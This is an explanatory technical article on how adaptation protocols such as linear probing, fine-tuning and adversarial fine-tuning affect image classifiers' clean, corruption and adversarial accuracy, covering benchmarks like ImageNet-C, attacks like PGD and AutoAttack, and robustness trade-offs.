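# Clean accuracy, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in adapted image classifiers

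## What do clean, corruption and adversarial accuracy mean for an adapted classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as bird species or types of tumour. Engineers usually build one by taking a pretrained model, which is a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of images, and adapting it to the categories they need. Adaptation affects how well the classifier does on ordinary photographs, photographs degraded by noise, blur or weather, and photographs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake.

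Researchers track these effects with three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images from the task's distribution that the model classifies correctly. Corruption accuracy is its accuracy on test images with common corruptions such as noise, blur, weather effects or compression. Adversarial accuracy is its accuracy on test images that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit. An adaptation procedure can raise one of the three and lower another, so an engineer can infer little from a single score about how a model will behave in use.

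### A bird classifier built on ImageNet

For example, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets*, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They adapted it to CUB-200-2011, a Caltech dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual split, also used in *PCNN* (2023), has 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing, which leaves about 30 training photographs per species.

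The network has a backbone and an output layer, or head. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Its early layers respond to simple local patterns, and its later layers combine these into larger structures. The head computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and converts the sums into probabilities. If h is the backbone and c the head, the classifier is f(x) = c(h(x)). The ImageNet head scores 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of the 200 bird species, so Branson and colleagues replaced it with a 200-species layer with random weights. They kept the backbone because features that separate 1,000 kinds of object are often useful for separating birds too.

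Thirty photographs per species is little data for training a large network, which is one reason adaptation is the standard workflow. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) lists others: one model can serve many tasks, training converges faster, the result generalises better than a model trained from scratch, and computing costs are lower.

A test photograph is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training photographs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, contrast this with out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source. For the bird classifier, that could mean pencil sketches of the same species or photographs taken through fog. Corrupted images are one of several kinds of out-of-distribution data. Caltech warns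 that CUB images overlap with ImageNet, so a pretrained network may already have trained on some of the in-distribution test photographs, which would make clean accuracy too high.

### The adaptation protocols

An adaptation protocol is the procedure that turns a pretrained model into a classifier for a new task or new conditions. Protocols differ in which weights they change and what data they need.

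Linear probing (LP) freezes the backbone and trains only the new output layer on the labelled bird photographs. Because the features are fixed, this training is ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

Full fine-tuning (FT) uses the same labelled photographs but updates every weight in the network. The new head starts from random values while the backbone is already trained, so Branson and colleagues gave the head a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times the backbone's.

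LP+FT trains the output layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network, both on the labelled photographs. Branson and colleagues tried it in 2014 to avoid unequal learning rates. Kumar and colleagues later analysed it as a way to limit feature distortion, the damage done when fine-tuning changes pretrained features only in the directions the new task's data cover.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the new head and a small set of other weights, and freezes the rest. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the main variants in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their sums. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into the frozen network. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768-by-768 matrix and thin matrices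 of width 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

Adversarial fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights and the labelled photographs, but it runs an attack on each photograph before training on it. It usually updates all the weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of this method, also includes a version that updates only the head.

Test-time adaptation begins once the bird classifier is in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a setting where only the incoming unlabelled images are available, not the original training set. The simplest method keeps the learned weights fixed and recomputes, from each batch, the averages and spreads that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale features. TENT, the method introduced in *Tent*, also adjusts the scale and shift applied after this step, which make up less than 1% of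 the parameters, to make the predictions more confident. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes EATA as filtering out some images before the update and adding a penalty against forgetting.

### Corruptions and attacks

Common corruptions arise without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, trace each type to an everyday cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost when ice crystals coat the lens, and blocky artefacts when software compresses the file. A photograph of an owl at dusk may have several of these corruptions at once, and they would be the same whichever classifier later received it.

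An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a particular model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The altered image may look identical to the original. The change depends on the attacked model's weights.

The definitions reflect this difference. Let (x, y) be a photograph and its correct species, drawn from the task's distribution D, and let C be the set of corruptions, weighted by how often they occur:

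$$\text{clean} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{corruption} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(c(x))=y]$$

$$\text{adversarial} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon]$$

Corruption accuracy is an average. If the classifier recognises the owl in four out of five degraded versions of a photo, that photo contributes four fifths of a correct answer. Adversarial accuracy gives no partial credit, so the photo counts as an error if any change within the limit makes the classifier get it wrong. Evaluators cannot try every possible change, so they run a particular attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak.

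The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ordinary digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a common budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to four levels. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall size of the change, so it allows larger changes to a few pixels if the others barely change. An adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack, norm and budget are reported with it.

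### One step of an attack

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L for its loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct species a lower probability. The attacker wants the change that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

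$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The attacker uses only the sign of each rate, moving every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. The values must also stay within the valid range, here 0 to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

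The table shows an attacker's second step on three pixel values from the owl photograph, with a budget of 4 levels and a step size of 3. The gradients are invented.

| Original value | Value before the step | Gradient of the loss | Value after moving by 3 | Permitted range | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 123 | +0.03 | 126 | 116 to 124 | 124 |
| 64 | 61 | −0.20 | 58 | 60 to 68 | 60 |
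| 254 | 255 | +0.01 | 258 | 250 to 255 | 255 |

The gradient at the middle pixel is twenty times as large as at the bottom one, but both pixels move by the same step before projection. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the others can change, so the attacker may as well change them all. PGD repeats the step, often ten times or more, and may start from a random point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

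Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changing each pixel value by 4 levels out of 255, which is hard to see, can change a classifier's answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose these values are scaled from 0 to 1, and a score is their weighted sum, with every weight of size 0.001. An attacker who moves each value by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 0.006. Good performance under random noise therefore doesn't guarantee good performance against an attacker.

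### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. For each batch of photographs, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. The attack must be rerun for every batch because a change that causes errors under earlier weights may not do so after an update. With ten attack steps per image, training takes about ten times as much computation as usual, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Adversarial fine-tuning is the same procedure started from pretrained weights. TRADES, a common alternative loss, combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a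 penalty for predictions that change under attack, scaled by a coefficient.

If the inner maximum were exact, a sufficiently low loss on a set of images would guarantee that no permitted change to them fools the model. PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, which gives some reason to trust the method but does not prove that a trained model is safe.

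### Why one update can move the three accuracies apart

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness in terms of the error set, which is the set of all possible images that the classifier gets wrong. Clean accuracy depends on how many of the original photographs are in this set, corruption accuracy on how many of their degraded versions are, and adversarial accuracy on how many photographs are within ε of any part of it. Updating the weights changes the error set, and can correct the classifier's answer on one photograph while moving the set closer to many others.

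The three quantities are not independent, though. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues give an exact relation. If noise of standard deviation σ around a photograph causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the nearest error lies at distance

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. In a small image of 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noise that revealed it. Here robustness to noise and robustness to attack rise and fall together. But fog, blur and compression do not scatter images evenly in all directions, and real networks are not linear, which leaves room for the two to part.

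For example, suppose the bird classifier has to tell two similar sparrows apart. The margin is the correct species' score minus the other's, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Before fine-tuning, the classifier relies on body shape. Fine-tuning adds many small weights on fine feather texture, which helps separate the species. Suppose also that blur removes the texture but leaves the shape intact, and that the extra weights let an attacker lower the margin by 2.0 instead of 0.6.

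| Weights | Test condition | Margin, photo A | Margin, photo B | Margin, photo C | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Clean | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Before fine-tuning | Blurred | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Before fine-tuning | Attacked | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 |
| After fine-tuning | Clean | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 of 3 |
| After fine-tuning | Blurred | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
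| After fine-tuning | Attacked | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 of 3 |

The same update raises clean accuracy, leaves corruption accuracy unchanged and reduces adversarial accuracy to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning would instead shrink the texture weights, because an attacker can exploit them. The classifier might then get photo A wrong as a tradeoff for getting B and C right.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, give much the same explanation for real networks, which is that as a model fits the new task, it picks up features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily disturb. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, also point to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple predictive features and ignore complex ones. Neither account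 implies that the three accuracies must always diverge. All three could have risen if fine-tuning had instead improved the classifier's use of body shape.

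## How are the two kinds of robustness measured?

Corruption accuracy is an average and adversarial accuracy is a worst case, so evaluators measure them differently. They test every model on the same set of corrupted images, but run an attack algorithm to make new adversarial images for each model.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by running 15 image-degrading programs on ImageNet's validation photographs.

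| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each program has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions, ranging from barely different from the original to almost unrecognisable. Some programs also add variation within a level, so no two foggy images have the same fog. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and provide four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for use while developing a method.

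Their main score compares a model with AlexNet, an early deep network. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) and its mean (mCE) are

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad mCE=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE_c$$

A model with an mCE of 100% does about as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

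A model can lower its mCE just by getting better at clean images. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error first, and measures how much accuracy the corruption takes away:

$$\text{Relative }CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

For example, ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If AlexNet misclassifies 88% of the noisy images, ResNet-50 misclassifies 80% as many, or 70.4%. ResNet-50 is still more accurate on these images, but its error has risen by 46.5 points and AlexNet's by 44.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is about 104%.

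Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%). Choosing between them by clean accuracy would therefore give a different result from choosing by either corruption score.

Mean corruption accuracy (mCA) is simpler, and needs no reference model:

$$mCA=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(1-E_{s,c}\right)$$

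Trivedi and colleagues use this kind of average for adapted models. It suits these models because AlexNet's published errors are for ImageNet's categories and don't measure how hard fog makes it to identify a sparrow. mCA and mCE can rank two models differently because mCE gives more weight to mistakes on corruptions that AlexNet handles well.

Scores from different papers may also differ because the corrupted images were prepared differently. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Some researchers instead corrupt the images in memory and skip the compression. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports both mCE and the plain average error, notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines.

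### Ten dissimilar corruptions

A model may do well on the 15 corruptions because its training images happened to resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 models on images altered by simple transformations that did not include motion blur. Geometric transformations still made the models much better at classifying motion-blurred images, while colour transformations did not help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and copies shifted sideways look a lot like motion blur when overlaid.

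They then built a second benchmark from corruptions unlike the first 15. They wrote 30 new corruptions and represented each by the average change it caused in a trained network's features. They chose the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and concentric sine waves. They matched the difficulty so that a model with default training had about the same error on both benchmarks.

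The table gives their error rates for a ResNet-50 trained with different augmentation methods, which alter the training images to make the model more robust. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AutoAugment uses learned combinations of standard transformations, and AugMix blends several transformed copies of each image.

| Training | Error on the 15 corruptions (%) | Error on the 10 dissimilar corruptions (%) |
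|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 on the new corruptions. Most of Patch Gaussian's apparent robustness was specific to noise-like corruptions. AugMix keeps more of its advantage. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new benchmark isn't simply harder.

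This matters for adaptation because fine-tuning recipes often include augmentation. Ngnawé and colleagues, for instance, randomly change brightness and contrast, which are both ImageNet-C corruptions. If a study compared their recipe with one that had no augmentation, a gain on ImageNet-C might come from the augmentation rather than from which weights the protocol updates. Trivedi and colleagues report accuracy on the 15 and the 10 corruptions separately, which makes such a gain easier to spot.

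### Rankings that change with severity

Averaging over severities loses information too. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 gradual changes, six of them weather effects such as snow and fog and eight of them styles such as cartoon and painting. The images come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a separate small set of LoRA weights added for each change and category. Multiplying those weights by a larger number makes the snow heavier or the picture more like a painting. The benchmark has 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet categories.

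Two of the models show why severity matters. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and CLIP ViT-L/14 was trained to match images with captions. The table gives their accuracy averaged over all 14 changes.

| Severity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

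ConvNeXt-B has a higher average than CLIP, but it is 3 points worse at the highest severity. It is therefore the better choice for light snow, but might not be for blizzards. The ranking also depends on whether the score is absolute or relative. ConvNeXt-B has the lower corruption error (0.359 against 0.445), but CLIP has a much lower relative corruption error (0.228 against 0.686).

Dünkel and colleagues also record failure points, the lowest severity at which a model gets a given picture wrong. Failures build up gradually as snow gets more severe, but in the cartoon style many occur at around severity 1.5. The researchers suggest that models may start to classify the picture as a comic book, which is an ImageNet category.

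This evidence has some limits for corruption accuracy as defined here, because the images are synthetic and changes of style are a different kind of shift from noise or fog. But when Dünkel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels, the ranking of the models again depended on the level.

### Norms and budgets

The common ℓ∞ budgets are 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If the attacker must save the image as an 8-bit file, these budgets allow 3, 5, 9 and 17 levels respectively for each color value in a pixel, or fewer when the original value is near the minimum or maximum.

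Any change allowed at a budget of 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true adversarial accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is failing. Adversarial accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as an error at every budget.

Budgets in different norms are on different scales. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would rule out that attack but allow a single pixel to change by much more than 4/255.

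Norms describe corruptions poorly. Brightening a photograph of an owl by 30 levels far exceeds a budget of 8/255, but the owl is still easy to recognize. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) argues that common corruptions in general keep the correct label even when their norms are large, and that norms are a poor measure of how different two images look. An engineer therefore can't use a model's accuracy at 8/255 to predict how well it will classify images taken in fog.

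### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, because an attack may miss harmful changes within the budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies several reasons why PGD misses them.

One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which the evaluator has to guess. Running PGD for longer doesn't necessarily fix a bad guess, because the loss often levels off after a few steps. An attack with 100 steps may be no stronger than one with 20.

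Another is the loss. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct category. Write $z_i$ for the model's score for category i, $p_i$ for the probability, and y for the correct category. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x CE=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

(CE here means cross-entropy, not corruption error.) If the model is almost certain of class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

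Suppose a classifier has two categories and scores the correct one 2 points higher than the wrong one. The wrong category has a probability of about 12%, so PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer to any image, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the lead is now 200, and the wrong category's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the classifier looks robust.

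In gradient masking, a model makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient, was ineffective. When they divided the model's scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

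They designed AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to find such problems by hand. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far.
- **APGD with a different loss.** This loss, the difference of logits ratio, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The attack aims at nine wrong categories in turn.
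- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again with nine target categories.
- **Square Attack.** This one uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so masked gradients don't stop it.

In its untargeted form, the loss in the second attack is

$$DLR=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and the ratio stays the same.

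A photograph counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. This gives

$$\text{true accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under AutoAttack}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any one of the four}$$

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower adversarial accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. Across the models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, switching APGD from cross-entropy to their new loss, with the same budgets, lowered the average accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

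A weak attack can also rank models incorrectly. If model A scores 30% and model B scores 25% under the same attack, A may be more robust, or its gradients may be less informative. AutoAttack makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out, and Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

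The main reason to use an attack weaker than AutoAttack is to save time. With a short APGD attack, Ngnawé and colleagues could test a model at every budget up to 16/255 in five minutes or less. AutoAttack took at least four hours, and sometimes a day or more. They ran AutoAttack on a few models as a check, and it lowered the scores of the four trained with their new method by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. The score of one model trained in the standard way fell from 2.70% to 0.80%, so about 70% of its small measured robustness was due to the weaker attack.

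### Why the adaptation studies' numbers don't compare

Three studies of adaptation that come up repeatedly in later sections used different attacks on differently trained models.

| Study | Attack | Budget | Models | Training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 15 steps | 1/255 | ViT-Base | Ordinary, seven methods |
| Trivedi and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 2/225 as printed, probably 2/255 | ResNet-50 | LP, FT, LP+FT and variants |
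| Ngnawé and colleagues | APGD, 10 steps; AutoAttack on a few models | 4/255 and 8/255 | Six pretrained models, including ViT-Base and ResNet-50 | Adversarial fine-tuning |

Li et al. and Ngnawé et al. both fine-tuned a ViT-Base on Caltech-256, a dataset of common objects. ViT-Base is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. Li's models had an adversarial accuracy of about 10% under several methods, while one of Ngnawé's scored 41.69% against an attack budget four times as large. A larger budget makes the attack easier, so it can't explain the higher score. Adversarial training is the likely main cause, but the two studies also used different attacks and models pretrained on different data, so these numbers don't show how many of the 32 points it accounts for.

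Comparisons within a study are safer, because the attack, budget and test images stay the same. They are still comparisons of upper bounds.

### Effective and relative robustness

Models with higher clean accuracy usually have higher accuracy under corruption too. Effective robustness is accuracy under a shift beyond what the model's clean accuracy would predict. To calculate it, a researcher plots clean accuracy against shifted accuracy for a group of reference models and fits a curve β through the points. For a model f with clean accuracy $A_{clean}$ and shifted accuracy $A_{shift}$,

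$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{shift}(f)-\beta\left(A_{clean}(f)\right)$$

Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model f into model f′:

$$\text{relative robustness}=A_{shift}(f')-A_{shift}(f)$$

These can have opposite signs. In this invented example, the intervention is a round of fine-tuning.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Predicted corruption accuracy | Measured corruption accuracy | Effective robustness |
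|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| After fine-tuning | 95 | 68 | 67 | −1 |

The relative robustness is +1, so the fine-tuned model gets more corrupted images right than the pretrained model did. But fine-tuning removed the pretrained model's advantage over typical models with the same clean accuracy. The pretrained model did much better on corrupted images than a typical model with 90% clean accuracy, and the fine-tuned model does slightly worse than a typical model with 95%.

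The measured result depends on the fitted curve. Dünkel and colleagues fitted straight lines to results from 16 ImageNet models and found that the slope varied with the type and severity of the shift. The line for the graffiti style, for example, was steeper at a higher severity. A curve fitted to light fog would therefore give misleading predictions for heavy snow.

### The area under the Pareto frontier

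Li and colleagues scored the whole fine-tuning run instead of only the final model. They measured clean and adversarial accuracy at many checkpoints, as often as every 50 training steps near the start. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The score is the area under this frontier after its two ends are extended to the axes.

Suppose a run has four checkpoints, with clean and adversarial accuracies of (60%, 25%), (80%, 20%), (90%, 10%) and (85%, 8%). The last is worse than the third on both measures, so it drops out. With adversarial accuracy on the horizontal axis and straight lines between the points, the area is

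$$0.10\times0.90+0.10\times\frac{0.90+0.80}{2}+0.05\times\frac{0.80+0.60}{2}=0.21$$

The maximum is 1. Li and colleagues' results range from 0.02 to 0.34, at a budget of 1/255.

A large area means that good compromises existed at some point in the run, but the final model may not be one of them, since adversarial accuracy can peak early and then fall. To end up with a good compromise, an engineer would have to attack the model on separate validation images throughout training and stop training at the right time. The area also depends on how often the researchers test the model, because they miss any brief peak between two checkpoints.

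### Expected robustness, and a choice between two dog classifiers

Ngnawé and colleagues propose expected robustness, which is accuracy averaged over perturbation budgets from zero to a target. If $A_\varepsilon$ is the accuracy at budget ε, and the target is $\varepsilon_g$, then

$$\text{expected robustness}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}A_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

They estimate the integral from measurements at steps of 1/255. For a target of 4/255, writing $A_k$ for the accuracy at k/255, this is

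$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\right)$$

They applied it to two versions of a ViT fine-tuned on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 dog breeds. One version was trained against attacks with a fixed budget of 4/255. The other used Epsilon-Scheduling, which starts with ordinary fine-tuning and gradually raises the attack budget to 4/255. The last two rows below are derived from their figures.

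| Measure | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 56.40 | 70.69 | Scheduled |
| Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 (%) | 19.97 | 15.69 | Fixed |
| Expected robustness (%) | 36.93 | 41.62 | Scheduled |
| Average accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 (%) | 36.5 | 41.1 | Scheduled |
| Share of correct clean answers that survive the attack (%) | 35.4 | 22.2 | Fixed |

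The fixed-budget model is probably better at 4/255, because the 4.28-point gap in adversarial accuracy is larger than the changes found when other models were rechecked with AutoAttack. This isn't certain, since those checks used a different network and images of cars and aircraft. Neither model beats the other on both clean and adversarial accuracy, so a Pareto frontier would include both.

Expected robustness favours the scheduled model partly because it gives every budget equal weight. Ngnawé and colleagues say that users can choose other weights to match the threat they face. Suppose that an attacker alters a share q of the images, always using the full budget of 4/255, and leaves the rest alone. The two accuracies are then

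$$\text{fixed: }56.40-36.43q\qquad\text{scheduled: }70.69-55.00q$$

The scheduled and fixed-budget models get the same share of dogs right when q, the share of images the attacker can alter, is about 0.77. Below that level, the scheduled model gets more right. A photo app for dog owners would be well below it. The fixed-budget model would do better above it, which might be the case for a system that receives mostly hostile uploads, but it would still get about 80% of the attacked images wrong.

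## Must robustness to attack cost clean accuracy?

Ngnawé and colleagues' fixed-budget dog classifier beat the scheduled one by about 4 points under attack, but its clean accuracy was 14 points lower. Researchers disagree about whether robustness to attack must reduce clean accuracy. On some artificial datasets, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. Nobody has shown that this is true of ordinary photographs, but the usual methods of training for robustness still reduce clean accuracy on them.

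### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple dataset with an unavoidable trade-off. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature usually matches the label, and the others are only slightly related to it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

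With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives an accuracy of 95%, and a single weak feature gives 51.2%. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The features then have a mean of −0.03y, the same as for the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same budget can't change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

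Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can escape the problem. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, accuracy under attack is at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier can reach using only the first feature.

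To see why, consider the 5% of clean examples whose first feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford mistakes on only 1% of all examples, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. Now take an attacked example whose first feature is right. Its weak features point to the wrong class, so it looks just like a clean example of that class with a wrong first feature. The classifier sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and this time they mislead it. Such examples make up 95% of the attacked set, and at most a fifth of them come out right, which gives 19%. (The other 5% look like ordinary examples of the wrong class. Using some of the permitted mistakes to get them right would lower the total.)

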